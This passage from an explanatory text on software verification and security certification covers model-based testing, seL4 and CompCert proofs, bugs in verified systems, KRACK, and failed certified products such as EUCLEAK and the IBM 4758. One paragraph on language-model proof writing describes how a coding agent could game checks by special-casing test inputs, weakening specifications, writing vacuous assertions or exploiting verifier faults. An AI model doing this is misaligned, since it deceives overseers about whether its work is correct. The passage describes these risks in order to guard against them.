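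With three devices each making one change to a list of three items, the model produced 4,913 tests, which covered all 86 branches of the merging code. The 36 handwritten tests had covered 18 branches, and about 8 million runs with random inputs had covered 79. One engineer spent a month on the model and tests. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) describes a more recent project on the storage engine of the company's main database. A model with two keys and two transactions produced 87,143 tests, which took about 40 minutes to generate and run.

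These suites cover the model within its bounds, not everything the product can do. They also require the tester to control the product's choices. Davis and colleagues did not use the method on the database server because its elections and delays are unpredictable, and forcing it to follow a path would have changed the behaviour they wanted to test.

An independent laboratory cannot copy a supplier's code into a model, but it can add faults to a model of the standard. For example, if the gate in the model allows a run after refusing three, the model checker finds the violation, and the laboratory turns it into a test of four consecutive runs. The laboratory can repeat this for every limit from 1 to 100 refusals in a few seconds. The longest resulting test, in which the gate must refuse 101 consecutive runs, detects all 100 faults, so the laboratory needs to add only that test to its suite.

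## Machine-checked proofs and what lies outside them

A model checker visits states one at a time, so engineers often limit their models to a few servers and a few log entries. A proof can cover any number of states because it relies on properties the states share. In a *machine-checked proof*, software verifies every step. Such a proof can be about the product's own code as well as about a model.

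### Proving the gate safe

The claim to prove is the gate's invariant, that no run succeeds without an unused approval. The engineer looks for a statement about the gate's states that implies this claim. Call it J:

J: if the gate is in Approved, there is an unused approval.

J holds at the start because the gate starts in Locked, where J requires nothing. For each of the four transitions, the engineer then assumes that J holds before it and checks that J holds afterwards.

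| Transition | Unused approval afterwards? | Why J still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Locked, approve → ok, Approved | Yes | An approval has just arrived |
| Locked, run → refused, Locked | No change | J requires nothing in Locked |
| Approved, approve → ok, Approved | Yes | An approval has just arrived |
| Approved, run → done, Locked | No, the run used it up | J requires nothing in Locked |

Only the last transition answers "done". It starts in Approved, where J guarantees an unused approval, so the claim is true.

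A statement like J, which holds at the start and is preserved by every transition, is an *inductive invariant*. The engineer can establish J for runs of any length by considering only one step at a time, because J holds after zero inputs, and if it holds after n inputs, the table shows that it also holds after n + 1, whichever input comes next.

The faulty gate has ten transitions, and nine of them pass the same checks. The tenth starts in Locked with the counter at three, where a run gives "done". J requires nothing in Locked, so there may be no unused approval, and the proof fails. Adding to J that the counter never reaches three doesn't help, because the refusal that takes the counter from two to three then violates J. Ruling out two moves the problem back to one, and ruling out one moves it back to zero, which J must allow because the gate starts there. No addition to J can work, because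 the claim is false.

A proof can fail even when the product has no fault. Suppose a gate resets its counter at every third refusal, but still contains old code that lets a run through when the counter is at five. The counter never gets that high, so the gate is safe, but the proof with J fails at the old code. The proof succeeds once the engineer adds to J the condition that the counter is at most two. Finding such conditions can take much of the effort of proving a real program correct.

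### What seL4's proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires "and nothing more". The last three words rule out hidden counters and undocumented overrides, the kind of extension that Dewar thought black-box tests could not find systematically. For some configurations, the seL4 project has also proved that the machine code matches the C code, and that the kernel stops programs from changing or learning one another's data without authorisation.

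The *trusted base* of a proof is everything that the proof assumes to be correct and does not itself cover. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the following, among other things:

- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel
- the hardware, and the kernel's management of its caches
- devices that can write to memory directly, which could overwrite the kernel if their drivers misbehave
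- for the secrecy proof, the absence of leaks through channels that the model leaves out, such as timing

The seL4 proof does not assume a correct compiler on processors where an automatic tool checks the machine code against the C code. Devices with direct memory access are a bypass in the sense used earlier, because they can change memory without making a request, even if the kernel checks every request from a program correctly. Anyone who claims no-bypass for a system built on seL4 therefore has to verify the drivers for these devices or show that the system has no such devices.

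The project reports no functional defects in the 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of use. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations. The project is reporting on its own product, and the verified code probably also received more scrutiny apart from the proofs. But both kinds of code are parts of one kernel, so differences in the developers' skill are unlikely to explain the difference in defects.

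seL4's developers still run hundreds of tests for every change. Some cover code that the proofs assume is correct, and some cover configurations that nobody has verified. Others check that the specification describes what the developers intended. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a multicore version and protection against timing leaks as work in progress.

### CompCert and random programs

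If engineers prove only that a gate's C code is correct, a compiler can still translate it wrongly. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. Its developers proved each of its 16 passes correct in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains that safety properties proved for the source code then hold for the compiled code as well.

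The proof starts after CompCert parses the source text and ends before the assembler and linker produce the executable. According to the CompCert project, neither the parsing nor the assembling and linking is verified. AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* describes a separate tool that compares the executable with the verified compiler's output. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, add that errors could come from the formal models of C and of the processor, or from the way the compiler calls external algorithms.

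*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) shows how much the proof achieved. The researchers built Csmith, the random program generator that Regehr later used to test Claude's compiler. They compiled each generated program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. They concluded that fixed test suites, the main way to test compilers, were inadequate for quality control.

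CompCert also had bugs. Six of them, all in the unverified part that reads the source code, made it silently produce wrong code, for example by treating −1 as larger than 1. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in one instruction. As a result, CompCert generated numbers that were too large, and the assembler rejected them.

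After that, Yang and colleagues spent six years of processor time testing the version under development and found no more wrong code. They found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, where all the other compilers had them. CompCert optimises less aggressively than its competitors, which leaves fewer places for bugs. But even with optimisation turned off, they found two cases of wrong code in GCC and nine in LLVM, another widely used compiler, so the proof is a more plausible explanation than simplicity alone. The result does not extend to features that Csmith did not generate, such as floating-point numbers and strings.

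Regehr, who helped create Csmith, later wrote that confidence in CompCert depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right. Comparing CompCert's output with that of other compilers is a way to test those descriptions without reading them.

A correct compiler also need not preserve a check whose source code has no defined meaning. In Google's Native Client, a routine code clean-up produced an expression that shifted a 32-bit number by 32 places, which the C standard leaves undefined. The compiler could then turn a security check into an instruction that did nothing. A proof about the source code can rule this out by showing that the program never executes an undefined operation, as seL4's proof does.

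### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

None of the bugs was in the protocols the servers use to coordinate, although the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs. They found 12 protocol bugs in a single year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Those systems were larger and had many more users to report bugs, so the totals are not directly comparable. But these protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly, and finding no protocol bugs in three implementations is impressive. Antithesis,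 which sells testing tools, describes bugs in other implementations of Verdi's protocol, Raft, in *finding bugs in raft implementations*. Raft's design has a formal specification, but Verdi's proof covered the code as well as the design.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the *shim layer*, the thin layer that connects the verified program to the network and disk, or in the software it relied on. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. For example:

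- Verdi assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of it had arrived.
- Chapar assumed a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. An old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one.
- Verdi truncated its saved copy of the data before the new copy was safely on disk, so a crash at that moment lost the data.
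- Verdi ran out of stack memory when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Here the code itself came from the verified part, but the proof did not consider memory use.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's code ensured that a request took effect only once, even if the network delivered it twice, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. In a payment system, such a change could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they defined the property they had proved differently. The other bug was in a sample program for Chapar, where an assertion repeated a condition that the program had just checked, so it could never fail.

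The other three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool read only the first message in the verifier's output and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed. It then accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's distribution also included incompatible files that made the prover crash, so a user could get a success message without any proof. The third bug made the verifier report that the files were verified if a user interrupted it.

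Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A verified part can violate its proved properties only if a programmer makes a mistake in the code and a fault in the specification or tools hides that particular mistake, whereas a single mistake is enough to cause a bug in the shim layer.

The researchers also applied a form of mutation testing to the specification. Their tool disables random pieces of the code and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may not require what those pieces do. The tool managed to disable IronFleet's protection against duplicates without making the proof fail, after an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts depending on the function.

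### A sorting bug that a proof attempt exposed

TimSort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, is also the default sorting method in Java and Android. It divides a list into stretches that are already in order and then merges them, storing the lengths of the unmerged stretches in a small array. Each length is supposed to exceed the sum of the next two. The lengths then grow so quickly from the end of the array to the beginning that a few dozen entries are enough for any list.

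de Gouw and de Boer describe how their group tried to prove Java's version correct and could not show that this invariant survives each step. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, which satisfy it, and the program adds a stretch of 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges 25 and 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. It checks only the last three lengths, finds that 80 is more than 45 + 30, and stops. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the invariant is false.

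With enough of these violations, the array overflows and the program crashes. Java's developers had already enlarged the array for medium-sized lists after an earlier bug report, and the smallest list that still caused a crash had more than 67 million elements in a very specific arrangement. Random testing had almost no chance of producing such a list. The group used the failed proof to construct one, which gave them an ordinary, repeatable test.

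The repaired version checks the last four lengths instead of the last three. The group verified it with a proof of more than two million steps, thousands of them manual. They left out two long methods that the tool could not handle, but neither method changes the lengths.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

In 2017, nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks used the WPA2 security protocol. When a device joins a network, the two sides exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret and that each side confirms the other's identity. That year, Mathy Vanhoef published KRACK, an attack that let an attacker decrypt traffic without violating either property.

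The device installs the key when it receives the third message. If the network gets no reply, the standard requires it to send that message again, and the device reinstalls the same key. This resets the number that the device uses to encrypt each packet, so the device encrypts new packets with the same key and numbers as old ones. An attacker who knows or can guess the content of one packet can then work out the content of another. An attacker within radio range can cause this just by blocking the reply.

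The proofs had omitted the rule that a device must never use the same packet number twice with the same key. This is a safety property, so a short trace can show a violation. A tester could have completed a handshake, resent the third message, and checked whether the packet numbers restarted. Running this test takes no special insight into encryption, but somebody has to think of the requirement first.

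As with EMV, the flaw was in the standard, so a conformance suite would have passed a vulnerable device. After the attack became public, the Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, planned to require its laboratories to test for the flaw.

A test for the original KRACK attack was not enough, because in 2018 Vanhoef and a colleague found variants that got around the first countermeasures. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, a later study, presents the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to reveal KRACK. The model includes several mechanisms that earlier proofs left out, such as a sleep mode, and the study gives the first formal argument that the improved countermeasures work.

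### Where tests can help

The faults in these cases fall into four groups, which sometimes overlap.

| Gap | Examples | Useful tests | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete specification | IronFleet's duplicate requests; the reused Wi-Fi key | Scenarios from people who did not write the specification; disabling code and repeating the proof | Requirements that nobody has thought of |
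| Unproved surroundings | The part of CompCert that reads source code; Verdi's disk code | Ordinary and random tests of these parts alone | Faults that need a rare sequence |
| False assumptions about the environment | Chapar's reliable network; Verdi's stack memory | Deliberately losing messages, failing disk writes or filling memory | Conditions that the laboratory cannot create or observe |
| Faults in the tools | IronFleet's build tool | Giving the verifier a false claim, which it must reject | A prover error that affects only an unusual kind of step |

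Tests work best on the unproved parts around a verified system and on the simpler faults in verification tools. The testing kit that Fonseca and colleagues built detects 13 of their 16 bugs, including ten of the 11 in the shim layer, two of the three in the tools and one of the two in the specifications. They designed the kit after finding the bugs, so it would probably detect a smaller share of new ones. But the shim layer, specification and auxiliary tools typically have only a few hundred lines, so a tester can test them much more thoroughly than a whole system.

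Specifications are the hardest to test, because a tester cannot take the expected answers from them. They might start from the harm that the specification should prevent, such as paying twice, and look for a program that causes it and still passes the proof.

### When language models write the proofs

Software proofs have been rare partly because they require so much expert work, some of which language models now do. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models were given formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs that a verifier would accept. They succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a largely automatic verifier, 44.2% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 26.8% in Lean, a proof assistant. The tasks differed between languages, so these scores are not a direct comparison of the languages. The paper suggests that Verus was harder because its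 proofs must handle machine-level details, such as numbers that grow too large to store, and that Lean was harder because most of the Lean in the models' training data was mathematics.

On DafnyBench, an older and easier set of tasks, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in the 2025 study, where 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one model. Newer models have probably improved on all these rates. However, models tested on DafnyBench receive a finished program and specification and only have to supply the missing hints, such as invariants. As *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out, the benchmark does not fully test whether a model can repair a specification or construct proofs within a large existing project.

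Starting from a description in ordinary language is harder because the model must also work out what to prove. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 11 such problems. Without further guidance, most produced no verified Dafny program. The best, Gemma 4-31B, solved six of the 11 with five attempts at each, though 11 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

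Proofs that take less work would be especially useful for code that agents write, since an agent can pass a public test suite by writing special cases for the test inputs. This doesn't work when the code needs a sound proof that covers every input. But an agent that can edit the specification can weaken the claim until it is easy to prove, or write an assertion that is always true, like the one in Chapar. It might also find a fault in the tools, such as counting a crash as success. Fonseca and colleagues note that the correctness of verification tools matters even more when the programmer is an adversary. A buyer should therefore have people review the specification and keep it where the agent cannot change it. The buyer should also repeat the proof on a separate machine, after checking that the verifier there rejects a false claim.

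## Certified security products that failed

Buyers of security products usually see a certificate rather than a proof. An official body issues the certificate after a laboratory examines the product. Researchers have later broken some certified products, and enough of the paperwork is public to work out what several examinations missed.

### What a certificate covers

*Common Criteria* is an international standard for evaluating security products, from smartcards to firewalls, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. The supplier first writes a *Security Target*, which lists the security functions it claims and specifies which part of the product a laboratory should examine. The list often has to match a *Protection Profile*, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. The laboratory follows the supplier's instructions to put the product into its *evaluated configuration*,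 the exact version and settings to which the certificate will apply. It then tests the product, looks for vulnerabilities and reports to a national authority, which reviews the work and issues the certificate.

In *SoK*, Patel (2026) classifies how these evaluations go wrong, using public documents and experience as an evaluator at one accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The certificate does not cover later versions, other settings, or features outside the boundary the supplier drew. A supplier can also turn a security function into an assumption. For example, if the Security Target leaves logins to the customer's directory server, the laboratory does not evaluate them. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) mention a certified camera whose evaluation treated its network interface as always trusted, so the laboratory probably never tested that interface.

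A Security Target for the payment gate could likewise assume that the only way to reach the payment system is through the gate. The gate could then be certified without anyone looking for a bypass.

*FIPS 140* is a narrower US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. The US standards agency NIST and a Canadian agency run the validation programme, and accredited laboratories do the testing. The standard's highest security level is 4. Schneier (2010) explains in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked* that a Level 2 certificate means only that a module uses certain good algorithms and has some ability to resist and reveal tampering.

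A certificate's conditions can limit what it covers. NIST's *Certificate #1306*, for a Kingston USB drive, applies only when the drive operates in "FIPS mode" and excludes two versions of the software that came with the drive.

### Tests of the list and searches for flaws

A Common Criteria evaluation includes two different kinds of examination. One of them, functional testing, resembles a conformance suite. For many products, official documents prescribe the steps for testing each requirement. To check a claim about encryption methods, the evaluator offers the device one method at a time and notes which ones it accepts. This could reveal, for example, that the device accepts only nine of the twelve methods listed in its Security Target.

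Conformance testing is good at exposing false claims, but it rarely covers how requirements interact. A device might correctly check for revoked certificates and resume interrupted sessions, yet resume a session whose certificate has since been revoked. According to Patel, the prescribed tests do not cover such combinations.

In the second kind of examination, *vulnerability analysis*, the evaluator looks for ways to defeat the product. For products evaluated against a Protection Profile, the evaluator usually searches public sources for known flaws and tries those that might apply, assuming an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Smartcard chips go through a much more demanding analysis, up to the highest of five levels, which assumes a highly capable attacker. But finding unknown flaws can't be reduced to a set of instructions, so the result depends on the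 evaluator's skill and the time available.

### Evidence that a product refused for the right reason

Most security requirements forbid something, so evaluators spend much of their time checking that products refuse what they should. Patel notes that a correct refusal is harder to document than a success. A recording of the network traffic shows when an encrypted connection succeeds, but when a server rejects a wrong SSH password, the recording shows only encrypted messages and a closed connection. The terminal doesn't display the password either, so the record depends partly on the evaluator's notes of what they typed.

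The reason for the refusal matters because something other than a missing approval can cause it. Suppose a tester sends the gate a run without an approval, but the tester's session has expired. The gate refuses because of the session, and would do so even if the approval check were missing. To rule this out, the tester can send two requests that differ only in whether they include an approval. If the gate pays the approved run and refuses the other, the approval probably made the difference. A log entry that gives the reason for each refusal would be further evidence, and Patel recommends that suppliers provide one.

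Some refusals are also hard to provoke. A device may have to shut down when its source of random numbers fails, but a tester often cannot make that source fail. The supplier may then provide a special version with a switch that triggers the failure. A pass shows that the special version shuts down, and the laboratory has to assume that the product on sale does the same.

Patel's account is based on one person's experience and gives no figures on how often these problems occur. It is still useful for judging a certified safety invariant, because the certificate looks the same whether the evidence for a refusal is strong or weak.

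### USB drives that ignored the password

In December 2009, the German security firm SySS reported a flaw in encrypted USB drives from SanDisk, Verbatim and Kingston. The drives encrypted data with AES, a strong standard cipher, and a program on the user's computer checked the password. If the password was right, the program sent the drive a string of characters that unlocked it. The string was the same for every password and every drive of that type. SySS wrote a small tool that made the program send the string after any password.

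Nextgov's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010) lists three affected SanDisk and Verbatim models as FIPS 140-2 certified and the affected Kingston drives as uncertified, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure* reports that all the drives had Level 2 certificates. NIST first said that the fault appeared to lie in the software that authorised decryption, not in the module it had certified. The certificates had not been revoked when Nextgov published its report.

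NIST's explanation fits the formal boundary but does not fully justify the design, because the drive itself accepted a fixed string as proof that somebody had entered the right password. In *Secure USB Flaw Exposed*, Bruneau (2010) passed on a colleague's observation that the string was the encryption key used inside the drives, and that every device had the same one. If that is correct, the weakness was partly in how the drives managed their keys.

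A test of the drive alone could have confirmed that it opened for the right string and stayed locked for a wrong one. A tester who set different passwords on two drives and compared what the program sent would have found the flaw almost immediately, but the program was outside the boundary. Buyers needed the data to be unreadable without the password, and that depended on both the drive and the program.

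### A secure box with unsafe software

IBM's 4758, a module that banks used to protect cryptographic keys, was certified at the highest FIPS level, but its evaluation had a similar gap. The hardware had layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that the evaluation did not cover the IBM software that controlled which operations a user could carry out with the keys.

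The module used triple-DES, a cipher with a 112-bit key made of two 56-bit halves. The cipher encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right and encrypts with the left again. If the halves are equal, the first two steps cancel out, leaving the older single-DES cipher with its 56-bit key. This made the module compatible with older equipment. An attacker could find a single-DES key by trying every possibility, so the software did not allow anyone to export a 112-bit key encrypted under a 56-bit one.

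The software did not bind the two halves of a key together, however. An attacker could do the following:

1. Have the module generate two 56-bit keys and find both by trying all possibilities, which took two days in 2001.
2. Combine the left half of one with the right half of the other. The module treats the result as a proper 112-bit key, but the attacker knows its value.
3. Export the bank's other 112-bit keys under this key and decrypt them.

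The search covers at most 2⁵⁷ possibilities, compared with 2¹¹² for an unknown key of full length. Each operation is legitimate, and the fault appears only when they are combined. More tests of the mesh and sensors would not have revealed it, because the attack does not involve them.

### The PIN pad and the paperclip

The next case is harder to excuse because the missing protection was on the list. When a customer pays with a chip card, a PIN pad reads the card and sends it the PIN. *Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) found that the British terminals it examined did not encrypt this message. Anyone who intercepted the PIN and the card details could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash.

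The researchers bought two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for less than $20 each. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, which let suppliers choose among several requirements. One was that inserting a PIN-stealing bug should take more than ten hours or cost over $25,000. The Ingenico had also passed an evaluation for the British banks' association APACS, whose Protection Profile required the device either to have a high probability of detecting a tapping device or to respond automatically.

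The Ingenico had a switch to detect someone opening the case and a sensor mesh to detect drilling. But it had an unprotected compartment at the back for optional cards, with small holes in the circuit board behind it. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through one of these holes to reach the data line. On the Dione, they drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. With practice, they could attach a tap in minutes. In a London shop, they recorded a journalist's card details and PIN during a transaction without setting off the tamper detection.

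The Ingenico device was only "Common Criteria evaluated", though people often cite it as a certified Common Criteria product that failed. APACS approved it based on a secret report by a laboratory it refused to name, and no government certification body had reviewed the work. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective and kept the devices in use, arguing that tampering was harder than the researchers described.

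Drimer and colleagues conclude that the devices did not meet the requirements. They add that perhaps no cheap, compact device could have met them, because a criminal could slip a thin circuit between the card and the reader's contacts. That attack was still hypothetical. If the requirements were impossible to meet, that would be a reason to change them or encrypt the PIN, but it would not explain why a laboratory passed a device that a paperclip could defeat.

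### EUCLEAK and a leak that lasted 14 years

Infineon's security chips had the strongest certificates of any product here. They protect keys in passports, login tokens such as the YubiKey 5, and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), which store keys inside computers. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the chips' cryptographic library leaked a secret through the time one calculation took. The library had been leaking for 14 years and had gone through about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis.

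The flaw affects ECDSA, a method of signing messages. To sign a message with hash h, the chip chooses a fresh secret number k, derives a public number r from it, and calculates

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where d is the private key and N is a public constant. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

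The weak point was the calculation of k⁻¹, for which Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depends on the numbers involved. The library multiplied k by a random mask beforehand to hide it, but Roche worked out that the mask had only 32 bits. An attacker can recover the masked number from the chip's electromagnetic signals and then try all roughly four billion masks.

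The attacker needs a few minutes of physical access to the opened device, then about a day of computing. Roche estimates that about €10,000 of equipment is enough. He still considers it safer to log in with an affected YubiKey than without one.

A functional test signs a message and checks that the signature is valid. Infineon's chips would pass any number of these tests, because their signatures were correct. They violated the requirement that timing must not reveal which secret the chip is using. Testing this requirement, like the rule about Alice and Bob, involves comparing runs, and it also takes an electromagnetic probe and an oscilloscope.

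The evaluators had to look for such leaks and could read the source code. Roche does not explain why they missed this one, but a likely reason is that nobody had published such an attack on the algorithm. He quotes a 2020 paper that considered the algorithm safe for this purpose because no such attack was known. But Roche noticed early on that the calculation's running time varied, which surprised him for such a sensitive operation. A strict rule against secret-dependent timing would have caught the problem without anyone having to invent an attack. Since the laboratories' detailed reports are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators overlooked the variation or trusted the mask to hide it.

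The 80 evaluations were not independent chances to find the flaw. They covered related chips with versions of the same library, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the laboratory that first certified a product usually repeats the evaluation. If evaluators work from the same list of known attacks, another evaluation adds little evidence about attacks not on the list.

Once Roche published the method, others could repeat the attack much faster. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks.

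### ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva

In 2017, researchers had already published a different flaw in Infineon's library, called ROCA, which affected how it generated keys for RSA, another signature and encryption method. The keys had a structure that allowed an attacker to work out the private key from the public one. The keys still worked correctly for signing and decryption, so they would pass a functional test. Unlike EUCLEAK, ROCA left a statistical pattern in the public keys, so a tester could detect it without access to the library's internals, but only by looking for that pattern.

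The certificates helped only to a limited extent in tracing the affected products. In June 2017, an official memo to EU members named two products. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library, and the memo did not alert the Estonian government, which learned of the problem only at the beginning of September, shortly before local elections with electronic voting. Janovsky and colleagues later linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those 16.

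TPM-Fail and Minerva both exploited the timing of ECDSA signatures. TPM-Fail affected several TPMs, including one with both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates. The published accounts do not establish why the laboratories missed the flaws, but one smartcard affected by Minerva, the Athena IDProtect, suggests a possible reason. The card used a separately certified cryptographic library with "fast" and "secure" sets of functions, and only the secure set protected against timing leaks. According to Minerva, the card probably used the fast set by mistake. If so, the library's certificate could be accurate even though the card was unsafe. But the card had its own certificate, so its evaluators should have checked which functions it called.

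### Which gap let each flaw through

| Product | What somebody had approved | What failed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted USB drives | The cryptographic module | Any password could unlock the drive | Part outside the boundary |
| IBM 4758 | Hardware and core software | The bank's keys could be exported and read | Part outside the boundary |
| Ingenico and Dione PIN pads | Resistance to tapping, among other things | A paperclip or needle could tap the PIN | Laboratory error, possibly with an unrealistic requirement |
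| Infineon chips (EUCLEAK) | Chips and library, against highly capable attackers | Timing revealed the signing key | Leak missed; no published attack on the algorithm |
| Infineon chips (ROCA) | The same kind of chips and library | Public keys revealed private keys | Key structure apparently not tested |
| TPM (TPM-Fail) | The chip and its firmware | Timing revealed the signing key | Leak missed; reason not public |
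| Athena smartcard (Minerva) | The card and, separately, its library | Timing revealed the signing key | Probably an unprotected mode of a certified part |

These gaps need different fixes. A part outside the evaluation boundary requires a wider evaluation, and an untested property requires a new test. If the standard itself lacks the requirement, as with the Wi-Fi flaw KRACK, the standard has to change first.

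An evaluation can also be sound for a configuration that customers don't use. Patel describes instructions that fail to produce the evaluated configuration, and settings that disappear when the device restarts. The instructions are often in a separate supplement, which an administrator may never have heard of. Patel suggests a command that shows administrators whether a device is in its evaluated configuration.

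Patching a certified product creates another problem, because the certificate does not cover the patched version. When Roche published EUCLEAK, Infineon had a working patch for the leak in its certified library, but according to NinjaLab, Roche's company, the patch had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's cybersecurity authority later issued three new certificates for TPMs with updated software. Many other devices in use, including older YubiKeys, cannot be updated.

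Common Criteria has a quicker procedure for minor changes to certified products, but these updates don't always remove known vulnerabilities. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that the feature would stay switched off. Another fixed three vulnerabilities three years after the product was certified, although all three were public before certification.

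### What 5,356 certificates show

Individual failures cannot show whether stricter evaluations lead to safer products. To study this question, Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software compared the products' names, suppliers and versions with entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and found matches for 684 certificates. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that 89% of the proposed matches were correct.

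The software linked 362 certificates to at least one of 3,114 known vulnerabilities. About 41% of the vulnerabilities became public before the product was certified and 59% afterwards. Most faults exist long before anybody reports them, so a vulnerability published after certification may already have been in the product when it was certified. The most common types of vulnerability, such as writing beyond the end of a memory buffer, were similar to those in open-source software.

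The researchers then looked for correlations between vulnerabilities and nine kinds of assurance requirement, each with several levels of strictness. For seven of the nine, stricter levels went with fewer vulnerabilities, but the correlations were tiny, at most 0.08 in magnitude. The overall assurance level, which combines many requirements, had no statistically significant correlation with the number of vulnerabilities.

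The link with severity was clearer. These six requirements went with less severe vulnerabilities on average:

| Stricter requirements for | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|
| Which items the supplier keeps under version control | −0.35 |
| How the supplier controls versions and changes | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.34 |
| Coverage of the supplier's tests | −0.33 |
| Independent testing by the laboratory | −0.29 |
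| Description of the product's interfaces | −0.24 |

For the overall assurance level, the correlation was −0.28. These relationships are better described as modest, although Janovsky and colleagues call them strong. Even a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the rankings.

The figures also don't show that stricter evaluation caused the difference. Careful suppliers may choose stricter evaluations and would have made better products anyway. Version control tops the list, which fits that explanation, since well-run companies tend to track versions and doing so doesn't in itself remove a flaw. The type of product matters too, because a simple device can meet strict requirements more easily than an operating system can. The table also leaves out products with no known vulnerabilities, because they have no average severity.

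The largest omission is smartcards, which the researchers left out of the correlations even though they undergo some of the strictest evaluations. The database contained too few smartcard vulnerabilities to include them, partly because the industry mainly reports vulnerabilities elsewhere. It listed only two distinct ones, ROCA and a flaw in the chip used in Google's Titan security key. The researchers also treated every part of a product as certified when matching vulnerabilities to products, so some of the vulnerabilities were probably in parts that were not evaluated.

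### Unpublished repairs and paid laboratories

The best defence of certification is that its successes are mostly invisible. If an evaluator finds that a device wrongly accepts an outdated protocol or a deliberately broken digital certificate, the supplier must fix the device to have it certified. The laboratory's detailed report stays unpublished, so customers hear only about the flaws that laboratories miss. A list of famous failures therefore makes certification look worse than it is.

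Patel partly supports this argument by describing how testing exposes false claims, which then delay the evaluation. But a supplier can often resolve the problem by amending the Security Target instead of the product. If the supplier withdraws the claim that the device rejects the old protocol, the certificate becomes accurate but the device is no safer. Public revision histories show that suppliers change their Security Targets during evaluations, but not how often they also fix a fault in the product.

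Roche's experience is indirect evidence that the chips were hard to attack. He first looked for a leak in another part of the signature calculation and found none, and the project took two years, with long pauses. But without a similar attempt on comparable uncertified chips, no one can say how much of that resistance came from the evaluations rather than from Infineon's engineers.

Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the supplier chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to evaluate its product. Critics argue that this encourages laboratories to be lenient, because the supplier can look for one that asks fewer questions. Murdoch and colleagues contrast this with a 1970 US government report, which recommended testing by experts acting for the authority responsible for a system, and the National Security Agency later evaluated products this way. Government bodies license the commercial laboratories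 and review their reports, but in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence. Laboratories with high standards had complained to them about losing business.

The PIN pads fit this criticism well. The banks and suppliers wanted approval, while customers bore much of the cost of fraud and could not see the reports. But the Ingenico's evaluation lacked the government review meant to restrain lenient laboratories, so its failure is weaker evidence against full certification. EUCLEAK fits less well. Specialist laboratories examined those chips under government supervision, and outside researchers had also considered the algorithm safe, so a laboratory with no commercial interest might have missed the leak too.

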